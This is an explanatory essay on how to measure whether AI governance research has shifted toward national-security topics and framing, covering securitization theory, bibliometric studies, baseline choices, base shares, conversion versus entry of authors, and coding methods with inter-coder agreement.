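# Measuring How Far AI Governance Research Has Shifted Toward National Security

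## What it means to say that AI governance research was securitized

In international relations, securitization is the process by which people come to treat an issue as a matter of security, which can justify measures outside normal politics. Critics have applied the term to AI governance research, the study of the rules, institutions and policies that shape artificial intelligence. They argue that the field has moved toward security topics, security institutions and the language of an arms race.

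Those who say AI governance research was securitized offer four kinds of evidence: publications and their citations, money, staff, and vocabulary. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, for instance, traces American controls on chip exports partly to "compute governance", the idea that restricting hardware is a way to control AI development. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) funded both the RAND think tank and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, and that people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office did key work on the export controls. The dispute over vocabulary is about the word "race".

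Transformer mostly describes the conduct of companies and officials, though, including newspaper advertisements, lobbying against state laws, and White House strategy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which argues that security framing turns policy choices into all-or-nothing questions of national survival, also draws on politicians' speeches and companies' submissions to the federal government. None of this is evidence about researchers, because companies and officials could adopt security framing without researchers doing the same, and the reverse could also happen.

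### Who does the research

The field's oldest institutions came to AI through philosophy. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset of 323 events covering both technical safety and governance, begins with the Future of Humanity Institute, which opened at Oxford in 2005 to study dangers to humanity's long-term future and closed in April 2024. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk followed in 2013. Governance became a separate branch in the second half of the 2010s. Its new institutions included the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and CSET, which Open Philanthropy launched in 2019 with $55 million over five years.

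Universities now share the field with think tanks, nonprofits, companies and government institutes. The government institutes include Britain's AI Security Institute, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Government bodies account for none of the early events in *A Genealogy of AI Safety* and 24% of those from 2024 to mid-2026, although its compiler warns that such counts partly reflect how thoroughly the recent years were searched. Some of these organisations are security-oriented centres, meaning that their stated mission is national or international security, but some others publish on security without having that mission.

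### How an issue becomes a security issue

The vocabulary of securitization comes from Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, whose 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* is the central text of the Copenhagen School. They treat security as a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, as a bet or a promise does. In a securitizing move, someone (the securitizing actor) presents a danger (the existential threat) to the survival of something valued (the referent object) and calls for exceptional measures. The move succeeds only if an audience accepts it.

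Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* contains every part of a securitizing move. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is the securitizing actor. The referent object is the "free world", whose "very survival is at stake", and the threat is that the Chinese Communist Party will recognize the importance of artificial general intelligence. The measure is a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy. Whether the move succeeded depends on who was meant to accept it, and the theory is of limited help in identifying that audience.

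Buzan and colleagues wrote that an issue is securitized "only if and when the audience accepts it as such", but they said little about who the audience is or how an observer could tell that it had accepted. *'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the theory and its applications, summarizes criticisms of this gap. One scholar it cites proposes treating a change of policy as the sign of acceptance, but this leaves open how large the change must be. Another, Mark Salter, divides the audience into popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, each with its own expectations. Audiences can also disagree, as in 2003, when Tony Blair failed to persuade the British public to support invading Iraq but secured Parliament's formal agreement.

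Salter's division matters for a research field because a think-tank report may persuade a Senate committee while other researchers ignore it. The report would then have succeeded in the elite setting and failed in the scientific one, and only its reception in the scientific setting bears on whether the field has changed. Securitization theory is also about issues, whereas AI governance research is a collection of people and publications. Calling it securitized stretches the word, and a critic who does so ought to say whether researchers are making securitizing moves themselves, accepting those of others, or doing something else.

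"Securitized" also implies criticism. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that the Copenhagen School distrusted efforts to extend "security" to more and more problems, because the concept tends to put the state at the centre and invite excessive responses outside legal and political constraints. One state's precautions can alarm another that cannot tell whether they are defensive, leaving both less safe. Critics who use the word are usually predicting harms like these as well as describing a trend.

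Grants and job changes fit more easily into the work of the Paris School, whose scholars look for security in routine administrative practice, than into a theory of speech acts. Didier Bigo, one of these scholars, studies police officers, border guards and intelligence officers as a professional field with shared interests and methods and its own ways of producing knowledge about threats. Such a field tends to absorb neighbouring problems. *‘Securitization’ revisited* recounts that migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking were grouped together because the people handling them came to occupy the same social space. This did not require anyone to declare an emergency. Another study in this line found that governments had used ordinary laws to set up waiting zones inside airports, even though such zones look like an exceptional measure.

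Academics often belong to these fields and lend scientific legitimacy to the claims made in them. Funding and staffing therefore count as evidence alongside language. A funder that paid for work on weapons and espionage but declined proposals on labour markets would, after five years, have changed what the field studies, even if none of its grantees wrote "existential threat". A researcher who spends two years in a defence ministry and returns to a university brings back contacts, habits and a sense of which questions are serious.

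A definition this broad can cover nearly anything. Morsut and Rhinard (2025) raise this problem for a related version of the theory in *The collective securitisation of climate change*. Once outcomes need not be urgent or exceptional, any new practice risks counting as securitization unless the analyst sets clear criteria. For AI governance research, a grant from a defence department is at most a reason to look at what the grantee then wrote.

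### Threat, risk and ordinary politics

One attempt at such criteria distinguishes two kinds of security talk from ordinary politics. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) takes this scheme from work that Mark Rhinard and colleagues published in 2024 and applies it to twenty-five texts about AI in the United States.

| | Threat-based framing | Risk-based framing | Ordinary politics |
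|---|---|---|---|
| The problem | Direct harm to the survival of something valued | Conditions that could lead to harm | Something people can measure, adjust and govern |
| The plan | Defend against an outside threat | Improve governance and build resilience | Get the most benefit, trading off against other goods |
| What it justifies | Exceptional measures, such as secrecy and unconstrained action | Precaution and safety margins | Compromise |

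Climate researchers have done most of the work of turning these columns into criteria for coding documents. Morsut and Rhinard look at a document's language, the kind of expert or authority it relies on, and the tools it recommends. *Dutch national climate change adaptation policy through a securitization lens* (2023) supplies word lists, with "urgent", "survival", "emergency" and "eradicate" on the threat side and "probability", "resilience", "precaution" and "scenario planning" on the risk side. Soldiers, police and surveillance systems also belong on the threat side, and risk scientists, insurers and risk matrices on the risk side. Barquet, Englund and Rhinard (2024), in *Climate adaptation in multi-level governance systems*, apply the same three criteria to Swedish climate policy.

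Scholars disagree about how far risk-based framing counts as securitization. Corry's *Securitisation and 'riskification'* gives the logic of risk a separate name, riskification, and ties it to "second-order security". The climate studies place threat and risk on one continuum and call both securitization. The choice of definition matters for AI because much AI governance research is framed in terms of risks, probabilities and safeguards, without an identified enemy. If that research counts as securitized, the field was securitized from the start and had little room to shift. Excluding it makes the claim of securitization narrower and much easier to test.

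European policy shows how extensively the logic of risk can be applied without an adversary. *Fortifying Digital Europe* (Lingevičius, 2025) analyses the European Union's AI policy as riskification, with a pyramid of risk categories and the aim of protecting fundamental rights, the democratic system and safety. The policy excludes military uses. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compares official American, European and Chinese texts. Because both papers study governments, their findings do not carry over to research publications, though their methods could.

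### When the thing to protect is humanity

Buzan and Wæver had focused mainly on states and similar groups, which readily cast one another as threats. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), they introduced macrosecuritization, in which the thing to be protected is humanity or the whole international system. A macrosecuritization can also gather many smaller securitizations around a single danger. Audiences are harder to find at this scale, since nobody governs on behalf of humanity.

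AI governance research has long been close to the idea of treating threats to all of humanity as security problems, because several of its founding institutes studied human extinction. In *Existential Security* (2020), the political scientist Nathan Sears proposed that security policy should put the survival of humanity at its core. His later dissertation, whose abstract appears in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, examined why states so often fail to act on such dangers. He concluded that "macrosecuritization" succeeds when the great powers agree and fails when they are rivals. *Against Aschenbrenner* uses this finding to argue that *Situational Awareness* makes failure likelier by casting AI as a matter of national security. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, are also wary of making humanity the object of security policy, and ask in their subtitle whether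 this means "safeguarding humanity or globalising power".

Researchers in a field could move from protecting humanity to protecting the United States without becoming any more alarmed. Critics who remember the Oxford and Cambridge institutes may have this change in mind, and counting alarming words would not detect it.

### One proposal written four ways

Take a proposal that developers should test powerful AI models, before release, for their ability to help someone make a biological weapon. An author could write it as ordinary politics:

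> Developers should test new models for hazardous biological knowledge and file the results with a regulator, as drug makers file trial data. The rule should cover only the largest models, since testing costs money and biologists need these tools. Legislators should review the threshold after two years.

With risk-based framing it becomes:

> Nobody can yet say how much a model adds to what a novice could learn from textbooks. Developers should measure this regularly, independent biologists should estimate the probability of misuse, and companies should hold back any model that comes within a set margin of the danger level.

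With threat-based framing:

> America's enemies want a weapon that could kill millions, and the next AI model may enable them to build it. The intelligence agencies must start testing every advanced model in secret now, with the power to stop a release without waiting for Congress or the courts.

And with humanity as the referent object:

> An engineered pandemic would cross every border and could end civilization. No government can protect its people alone. Every state that hosts a leading developer must accept the same tests and inspectors before another such model is released.

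The laboratory work might be nearly identical in all four versions, but they differ in who sees the results, who can stop a release, and whether anyone can appeal. The last version is also threat-based, but it could have discussed humanity in the calmer language of probabilities, so a coder has to record the referent object separately from the framing.

The proposal could become law without being presented as a response to a threat. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells observe that requiring developers to report their tests is within normal politics, as similar requirements are in the drug and aviation industries. They think AI would probably have to be securitized before a government could register, monitor and control every system above some level of capability.

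They also doubt that national and global framings always conflict. A state that makes its own developers limit what models can do in biology, purely to protect itself, also makes other countries safer. By their account, states gave up biological weapons programmes out of national interest and negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention afterwards. The framings conflict when the national aim is to win, because each state then has a reason to militarize the technology and take less care.

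### Four claims that share a word

"AI governance research was securitized" can mean that more of the work is on security topics. All four versions of the biological-weapons proposal would count as security work in this sense, but the boundaries of the category are unclear. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), a scoring scheme for AI policy, defines "national security" by adversaries who use AI for espionage, cyberwarfare, disinformation or military advantage. It puts testing and audits in a separate category, "safety and security", which covers protecting people and systems from the harms of AI deployment. A test for biological weapons could fall under either heading. Terminology also makes classification harder, because English "security" usually implies an attacker and "safety" need not, as Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) points out,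 while Chinese has one word, *ānquán*, for both.

Saying that AI governance research was securitized can mean that more of the work uses threat-based framing. A work's topic and framing often don't match. An economist can write about chip export controls as a trade-off between lost sales and delayed competitors, and an essay on school curricula can warn that the nation will perish without more engineers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews a literature that dwells on rivalry between the United States and China, but reports that scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a name for AI competition as a whole because they consider AI a general-purpose technology, not a particular weapon.

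A third meaning is that more of the work takes place in or for security institutions. A CSET paper on immigration rules for computer scientists would count regardless of its content, but a philosopher's paper on autonomous weapons, written at a university on a humanities grant, would not. An institution's name is weak evidence of this shift. The Center for AI Policy worried that Britain's renamed institute might narrow its focus, but conceded that an institute can change its name without changing its work.

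The remaining claim is that the change is unwarranted. Unlike the others, it cannot be established by counting papers, grants or job moves, because it depends on how much attention the dangers deserve. Securitization theory does not address that question, since it sets aside whether a threat is real.

All three descriptive claims can be true even if the shift toward security was not a mistake. Suppose AI models became much better at helping people break into computer networks. Researchers would probably publish more papers on hacking and warn more often about hostile states, and more of them would work with the intelligence agencies that hold the relevant evidence. The shift would be real, but it might also be the right response to the danger. To show that it was a mistake, a critic would need evidence that researchers overestimated the danger or neglected a worse problem to study it.

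## Defining the field, the period and the baseline

Anyone measuring whether AI governance research moved toward security must first decide whose work counts. Three populations are plausible: articles in academic journals, reports by think tanks and nonprofits, and the output of the smaller community concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. They overlap because some researchers write for journals, policymakers and online forums in the same year, but a trend in one may not appear in the others.

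### Whose work counts

Journal articles are the easiest publications to count. Two commercial databases, Web of Science and Scopus, list them with their abstracts, keywords, affiliations and references, so another researcher can repeat a search and get roughly the same result. Both databases leave out most of the briefs, reports and blog posts that institutes publish on their own websites. *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) used Scopus to rank the twenty institutions with the most publications on AI safety. RAND, CSET and GovAI are not among them, and all twenty are universities except Google, DeepMind and a Dutch applied-research organisation.

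Counting think-tank work requires a list of organisations. AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022), an edition of Stanford University's yearly survey of AI, counted American policy papers from 55 organisations: 19 think tanks and policy institutes, 14 university programmes, 9 civil society groups, 9 industry and consultancy bodies, and 4 government agencies. It counted anything from a research report to a blog post as a policy paper if it addressed AI and made specific recommendations to policymakers. The compilers gave each paper a primary topic and, where it touched on other issues, secondary ones.

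In 2021 the most common primary topic was "Privacy, Safety, and Security", followed by innovation and technology, then ethics. International affairs and international security came fourth of seventeen. The top category is of little use here because it combines papers on medical records with papers on hostile hackers. Still, international security placed much higher in this ranking than in any of the journal studies described below. One year's ranking can't show a trend, but it suggests that think tanks and journals focused on different topics before the debate about securitization intensified.

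A fixed list of organisations also misses any security-oriented centre that opened later, so it can only show changes in what the 55 publish. An updated list would include new centres, but it would mix changes in what the older organisations publish with changes in which organisations exist.

The catastrophic-risk community is the hardest population to define. Its members publish on preprint servers, forums and institute websites as well as in journals, and no database lists them. Identifying members by employer, by funder and by citation links would produce three different lists. Some of their work is indexed in Scopus, where Azmi and colleagues found the keywords "existential risk", "superintelligence" and "value alignment" closely linked.

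This community could shift heavily toward security while barely changing the average for the whole field. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it writes 100 of a field's 6,000 papers, and that the share of its papers on security rises from 10% to 60%. The field's overall share would rise by less than one percentage point. Critics who point to Open Philanthropy's grants are mostly describing think tanks and the catastrophic-risk community, so a survey of law journals could not test their claim.

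### What maps of the journal literature found

A bibliometric map is a statistical summary of a body of publications. Researchers make one by searching a database, removing duplicates, counting keywords, and linking keywords that occur in the same papers. Each group of closely linked keywords represents a theme.

*AI spring and its regulation discourse* (Debelak, Pevcin and Hržica, 2026, *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*) is the map closest to AI governance as lawyers and public administration scholars understand it. In *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) looked for research on the kinds of AI system that the European Union's AI Act prohibits or classes as high-risk. *Charting the Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Qiu, Cheng and Huang, 2025) is a much larger map of AI ethics, and *Artificial Intelligence in Public Sector Governance*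 covers AI in government. The table lists them alongside the Scopus study of AI safety.

| Map | Database and period | What the search required | Works | Leading themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debelak and colleagues | Web of Science, 2018–2025 | AI; an accountability or compliance term; a governance or public administration term; and the EU, OECD, Council of Europe or international law | 209 | Accountability, human rights, law, transparency |
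| Kim and colleagues | Web of Science, all years to 11 October 2024 | AI; governance or regulation; and terms for the AI Act's system types | 510 | Education, ethics, ChatGPT, privacy |
| Azmi and colleagues | Scopus, 1995 to 20 June 2025 | "AI safety" or "safe AI" | 608 | Reinforcement learning, deep learning, language models, safety engineering |
| Qiu and colleagues | Web of Science, 2015–2025 | AI and ethics | 6,084 | Fairness, privacy and data security, medicine, education, generative AI |
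| *Artificial Intelligence in Public Sector Governance* | Scopus, 2021–2025 | AI in public-sector governance, English-language journal articles | 263 | Public policy, ethical technology, decision-making |

National security is not a leading theme in any of the five. Debelak and colleagues come closest, with one of seven keyword clusters grouping "autonomous weapons" with "state", "future", "corporations" and "digitalization", but they place autonomous weapons at the edge of the literature. In the AI safety map, "cybersecurity" and "adversarial attacks" appear as technical problems of making systems robust, and "security" in the ethics map means data security.

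This is evidence against a shift across the whole field. Most of the papers are recent, with 131 of the 209 in the *Frontiers* study and more than half of the 608 on AI safety dating from 2024 or 2025. If many journal authors had turned to security, security terms would probably rank high even in a list that pools all the years. Debelak and colleagues also tracked keywords over time and found that from 2023 the papers converged on law, ethics and governance.

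The strength of the evidence depends on the search terms. A paper on American chip exports to China need not mention accountability or the Council of Europe, but it could not have entered the *Frontiers* study without terms of both kinds. Debelak and colleagues acknowledge that their search terms favour European and Western policy settings. The system types in the EU AI Act include policing, border control and critical infrastructure but not defence, so Kim and colleagues had little chance of finding research on military AI. Education's lead in their results is also partly due to wording. "Self-regulation" and "self-regulated learning", terms from the psychology of studying, are among the most frequent author keywords, presumably because the search for "regulation" matched them.

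The search for "AI safety" had no such restrictions, but most of the papers it returned were not governance research. Computer science, engineering and mathematics account for about 67% of their subject labels, and the social sciences for 7%.

A different search can produce the opposite result. *Bridging AI Governance and Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Wei, Chang and Sha, 2026) applied topic modelling, which groups documents by the words they share, to papers from several databases. Threats and security controls dominated, and the social side of governance appeared less often. This study could be cited as evidence of securitization and the *Frontiers* one as evidence against it, but the difference between their results largely reflects their search terms. *The State of Artificial Intelligence Research in the Context of National Security* maps a separate literature on AI for surveillance,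 cyberdefence and military operations. Before counting, researchers have to decide whether those papers belong to AI governance research by asking if they study the rules and institutions that shape AI.

A fairer test would start from a search that favours neither answer. Kim and colleagues ran one as an intermediate step, narrowing more than 220,000 AI papers in Web of Science to about 6,000 that also mentioned governance or regulation. A researcher could draw a random sample of those 6,000 from each year, discard the irrelevant papers by hand, and classify the rest by topic and frame. None of the five maps used this method. Their results make it unlikely that academic AI governance research as a whole turned to security, but they can't rule out a moderate shift in that direction, and they barely cover think tanks or the catastrophic-risk community.

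### Which year to start from

Measuring a shift requires choosing a baseline year to compare later research against, and there are reasons to choose 2017, 2019 or 2022.

Research on AI governance began to appear in significant numbers in 2017, according to Kim and colleagues. In December of that year, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Debelak and colleagues give this as a reason for beginning in 2018, though their search had no date limit and found nothing earlier. There was little to measure in 2017. Azmi and colleagues found ten publications on AI safety for that year and 198 for 2024, so one more security paper would have changed the share by ten percentage points in 2017 and by half a point in 2024.

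The numbers were somewhat larger by 2019, but CSET opened that year. With a baseline from 2017 or 2018, everything CSET has published counts as part of the shift, while a 2019 baseline already includes its first work. Testing the complaint that funders created security-oriented centres requires a baseline from before they did so. A critic who says that researchers became more alarmed as language models improved could reasonably start later.

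Late 2022 is a natural dividing point for a before-and-after comparison, but the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China that October and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. A later jump in security research could be a response to either event. Publication delays also make the timing harder to interpret. A think tank can respond to a new rule within weeks, but a journal article published in early 2023 was probably written before either event. Comparing 2022 with 2023 could therefore show a jump among think tanks and none in journals, even if both groups of researchers reacted on the same day.

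The choice of baseline year can create or hide a trend. Suppose security made up 30% of a field's publications in 2017, 18% in 2019, 27% in 2022 and 30% in 2025. The 2025 share is unchanged from 2017, but up 12 points from 2019 and 3 points from 2022. All three comparisons are accurate, and an advocate could pick whichever one supported their case.

Real series are just as uneven. The organisations that the AI Index tracked published 273 policy papers in 2020 and 210 in 2021, and the next edition, AI Index (2023), gives 284 for 2022. Output in 2022 was 4% higher than in 2020 but 35% higher than in 2021.

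The best protection is to publish the figure for every year, so that readers can try other starting points. If a single baseline is necessary, an average over two or three years is less sensitive to one odd year, and researchers should choose it before seeing the results. The catastrophic-risk community may need an earlier baseline than the others, since it already had its own institutes by 2005. Starting in 2017 would leave out the period in which it developed its focus on human extinction. It would also miss any shift that began before 2017 from protecting humanity to protecting a state.

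### Why counts need a base share

Publications on AI safety in Scopus rose from 31 in 2019 to 198 in 2024. If a fifth of them had concerned security in every year, the number of security papers would have grown from about 6 to about 40 without any change in the field's focus.

The remedy is to divide by the size of the field. The base share is the number of security-related items divided by all items of the same kind in the same period:

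> base share = security-related publications ÷ all publications

In this example, security's share is 20% in both years. Only a rise in that share would indicate that security had gained ground on other subjects.

The number of security papers and the total it is divided by must come from the same source. Debelak and colleagues ran their search in a second database as a check and found considerably different growth. Between 2023 and 2025, the yearly total rose from 26 to 86 in Web of Science and from 16 to 162 in Scopus, which covers more conference proceedings and regional journals. Twenty security papers published in 2025 would be 23% of the Web of Science total but 12% of the Scopus total. An analyst who took the security papers from one database and the total from the other could therefore find a trend that doesn't exist. Mixing kinds of publication has the same effect, such as dividing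 the number of think-tank blog posts on security by the number of journal articles.

Incomplete years distort counts more than shares. The Scopus search on AI safety ended on 20 June 2025 and found 120 publications for that year. Comparing this with an earlier full-year count of 198 would suggest a decline. The share of security papers in the half-year is still usable unless those papers cluster in certain months.

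A subject's share of papers can also mislead, because a surge in one subject lowers the share of every other, even if nobody stops working on them. In the sample that Kim and colleagues analysed, papers on AI in education rose from 37 in 2023 to 95 in roughly the first nine months of 2024, many of them about ChatGPT. Security's share could therefore fall while security research grows and becomes more influential, so it helps to report the count alongside the share and to recalculate the share without the subject that surged.

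### Conversion and entry

The base share can rise through conversion, where people already in the field change their work, or through entry, where new people arrive with different interests. Either can produce the same overall figure, and critics of securitization usually don't say which they mean.

Every number in this example is invented. A field begins with 200 authors, 20% of whom work mainly on security. Some years later it has 600 authors, 45% of whom work on security. All of the original 200 are still active.

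| Group | Authors | On security | Share on security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole field at the start | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Original authors at the end | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| Entrants | 400 | 220 | 55% |
| Whole field at the end | 600 | 270 | 45% |

The share has risen by 25 percentage points. To divide the rise, compare each group at the end with the field's original 20%, and weight the difference by the group's part of the final field:

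> conversion = (200 ÷ 600) × (25 − 20) = 1.7 points
>
> entry = (400 ÷ 600) × (55 − 20) = 23.3 points

Entry accounts for 93% of the change. The original authors hardly moved: a net ten of them took up security.

That result would weaken one version of the critics' claim and strengthen another. The example gives little evidence that grants, government contacts or fear of China led established researchers to abandon their earlier subjects. The share of authors working on subjects other than security, such as labour markets and discrimination, fell from 80% to 55%, but their number rose from 160 to 330.

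The critics would do better to argue that funders and institutions rebuilt the field around a different kind of recruit, which could happen without anyone changing their mind. Scholars of the Paris School describe a similar process, in which people who already share a professional interest in security take over a problem. The evidence would then be in hiring and grants, and interviews asking veteran researchers whether they felt pressure would miss most of it.

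If the field had stayed at 200 authors while the share working on security rose by the same 25 points, conversion would explain the whole rise. A net 50 people would have switched to security, and the number working on other subjects would have fallen from 160 to 110. This is much closer to what people imagine when they hear that security "took over" a field. The figures would not show whether those people switched because of funding or because of evidence.

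Departures also change the share. If 50 of the original 200 authors had quit, none of whom worked on security, the remaining 150 would include the same 40 security specialists, and the share would have risen from 20% to 27% even though nobody had switched to security or joined the field. A full calculation therefore needs a third term for departures. This matters if researchers who dislike the shift toward security respond by moving to another field, because their leaving would raise the share. Net figures also hide movement in both directions. The net ten who took up security in the worked example might be 30 who moved in and 20 who moved out.

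The hardest practical problem is deciding who is new. A computer program would normally count someone as an entrant when their name first appears in the data, but that can depend on the database or on the author's wording. Debelak and colleagues compared databases and found that well-known authors such as Brent Mittelstadt appeared in the Web of Science results but not in those from Scopus, while others appeared only in Scopus. A scholar who had written about autonomous weapons for a decade might also look like an entrant in the year she first put "AI governance" in an abstract. If many of the 400 were people like her, some of the apparent entry would be existing security scholars changing their vocabulary. Checking each apparent entrant's earlier publications, on any subject, would catch most of these cases.

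None of the bibliometric maps separates conversion from entry, so the proportions are unknown. Entry probably matters a good deal, given how fast the literature has grown. Debelak and colleagues describe a small group of early authors whose work from 2018 to 2021 receives most of the citations, and many new authors in 2024 and 2025. Classifying the papers in their data author by author could help show whether the new authors brought an interest in security with them.

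## Classifying publications by topic and frame

Calculating a base share requires deciding which publications are about security. Content analysts, who study texts by sorting them into categories, have a standard procedure for this. They write a codebook, a set of categories with rules for applying them, and draw a sample of texts. Two people label the sample separately, and the analysts measure how well their labels match. If thousands of texts remain, a program labels them, and the analysts use the human labels to estimate its errors.

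Researchers have used parts of this procedure on laws, government strategies, one company's publications and a mix of American texts about AI. No published study appears to have applied all of it to AI governance research.

### Writing the codebook

A codebook for testing the securitization claim has to record topic and frame separately. A frame is a way of presenting an issue that selects some of its features and suggests a cause, a judgement or a remedy. Four questions would cover most of the disagreement between critics and their opponents.

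| Question for the coder | Possible answers | Rule for a hard case |
|---|---|---|
| What is the main topic? | National or international security; security of computer systems; safety of AI systems; something else | Go by the question the author set out to answer, whoever the publisher is |
| What is the frame? | Threat-based; risk-based; ordinary politics | Choose "threat-based" only if the author names an adversary or direct danger and calls for exceptional measures |
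| What needs protection? | A state; a group of people; humanity; nothing named | Go by whose harm the author describes |
| What is the author's stance? | Adopts the frame; reports it; rejects it | An author who quotes a senator on the "AI race" in order to disagree rejects the frame |

Coders can easily overlook a publication's stance. A paper criticizing the arms race may use "adversary" and "national security" frequently, and without a rule for such cases, a coder would count it as part of the shift toward national security.

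Authors can also treat something as a security problem without using the word "security." *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025), a study of government strategies, began its coding scheme with eight broad objectives, including national security and economic competitiveness. For forecasting methods, it recorded both documents that named a method and documents that used one without naming it. Coders could record explicit and implicit security framing in the same way and check whether a trend appears in both.

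Categories that come only from theory can miss what authors write about. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of reports by AI committees in American states, drew seven of its 18 reports at random to develop codes. Researchers independently read the reports assigned to them and proposed codes, some from existing theory and some from the texts. One researcher then applied the finished codes to all 18 reports and presented the findings to the others for agreement. This is a sensible way to build a codebook, but because the others had already seen the results, their approval doesn't show how often an independent coder would have chosen different labels.

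A codebook must also specify whether a text can have several main topics. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) defines a primary topic as the main focus of a policy paper, yet its chart for 2022 contains about 550 primary-topic labels for 284 papers. International affairs and international security was a primary topic of 34 papers, which is 12% of the papers but 6% of the labels. An analyst could use either figure as a baseline, but switching between them mid-series would halve or double the result.

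### Choosing the texts

A random sample has to be drawn from a list, which a database can provide for journal articles. For think tanks, *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (2026) lists more than 100 American organisations, with a code for each one's ideology and, for most, its place in a 2020 ranking. An analyst would probably have to add younger institutes devoted to AI to this list, and could then collect everything the organisations published on AI and draw a fixed number of texts from each year.

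The sample also has to be large enough to detect the change being measured. If an analyst codes 200 texts from one year and 20% concern security, chance makes that figure uncertain by five to six percentage points in either direction. The difference between two such years is uncertain by about eight points. Samples of this size would be enough to detect a rise from 20% to 40%, but an apparent rise from 20% to 25% could be due to chance.

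Different kinds of publication need separate samples, because the same people write differently for different readers. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) studied 424 articles on OpenAI's website and 180 publications that the company wrote or co-wrote. Some form of the word "ethics" appeared in 3.8% of the web articles and 17.2% of the publications. If a research institute moved from journal articles to blog posts, its vocabulary could change this much even if its researchers' views did not.

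Before coding begins, the analyst should remove publishers' names and dates from the texts where possible. A coder who knows that a brief came from a security-oriented centre may read a threat into it, and a coder who expects the field to have shifted toward security may be quicker to code recent texts as security-focused.

### Measuring agreement between coders

Suppose two coders label the same 100 texts as "security" or "other". Each marks 30 as security, and they agree on 80 of the 100. That sounds good, but two people who guessed at those rates would often agree by luck. They would both choose "security" for 9% of the texts (30% × 30%) and both choose "other" for 49% (70% × 70%), so chance alone would produce 58% agreement. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure, is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the coders covered:

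> kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Content analysts commonly require about 0.8 and accept tentative conclusions down to about 0.67, so these coders fall short of both thresholds. Of the 40 texts that at least one coder marked as security, both marked 20, and each marked another 10 that the other did not.

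Percentage agreement is even less informative when security texts are rare, as they may be in the early years of a series. If two coders each mark five of 100 texts as security texts and pick entirely different ones, they still agree on 90% of the texts, but their kappa is slightly below zero.

When kappa is low, the coders discuss the texts they disagreed about, make the rules more precise and test them on new texts. They should calculate kappa separately for each question in the codebook. Frame will probably be harder to agree on than topic, because a coder has to judge whether a proposed measure is exceptional. If kappa were 0.85 for topic and 0.5 for frame, the analyst could report a trend in what researchers study but not in how they present it.

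Coders can reach a high kappa, which measures their agreement, even when the categories are wrong. For example, two coders who both count every paper about software patches as national security will agree perfectly on those papers.

### A hand-coded comparison of American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded their twenty-five texts by hand, using software to organise the codes. The texts came from American government bodies, technical and scientific organisations and experts, and the press (CNN and the *New York Times*). They began with codes from securitization theory, added more after a first round of reading and ended with thirty. They counted each use of a code on a passage as one coding.

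The clearest contrast is between President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised the president and Congress.

| Share of all codings in the document | Commission's 2019 report | Biden's 2023 order |
|---|---|---|
| Militarization | 10.67% | 1.60% |
| Regulation | 3.34% | 20.32% |

The commission referred to China 696 times. In Biden's order, "risk" alone made up 42% of the codings. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the commission used threat-based framing and the White House used mostly risk-based framing. They attribute the difference partly to the institutions' mandates.

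That explanation is plausible, because a national security commission was likely to write about armed forces. But the documents also come from different administrations. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that most of the threat-based government texts date from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's, but they call the evidence for a presidential effect inconclusive. Two documents from bodies with different jobs can't show whether American AI policy became more or less militarized between 2019 and 2023, although treating them as a time series would suggest it became less so.

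Some of the codes also mix topic with frame. Militarization made up 43.7% of the codings in a 2020 Congressional Research Service report, four times the commission's figure. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells interpret this as a greater focus on immediate threats, but the Research Service writes nonpartisan briefings for legislators, and this one was about AI and national security. The report would contain many passages about military uses of AI even if its author presented all of them as ordinary budgeting matters.

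The codes that appeared together are better evidence of two distinct ways of writing. "Regulation" occurred with "risk" 66 times, with "threat" seven times and with "adversary" once. "Militarization" occurred with "adversary" 18 times but also with "risk" 27 times, so the word "risk" doesn't reliably identify risk-based framing.

Technical organisations and experts mostly named humanity as what needed protection. Three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among scientists, used the language of risk to do this and called for international governance. The two exceptions were Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which appealed to the "free world", and Project 2025, a political programme compiled by conservative think tanks, which called for an end to aiding the Chinese Communist Party's approach to AI. These texts are the closest in the study to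 AI governance research, but they are public statements, an essay and a party-political agenda. They show that experts addressing the public can choose either referent object, but they reveal little about what researchers put in their papers.

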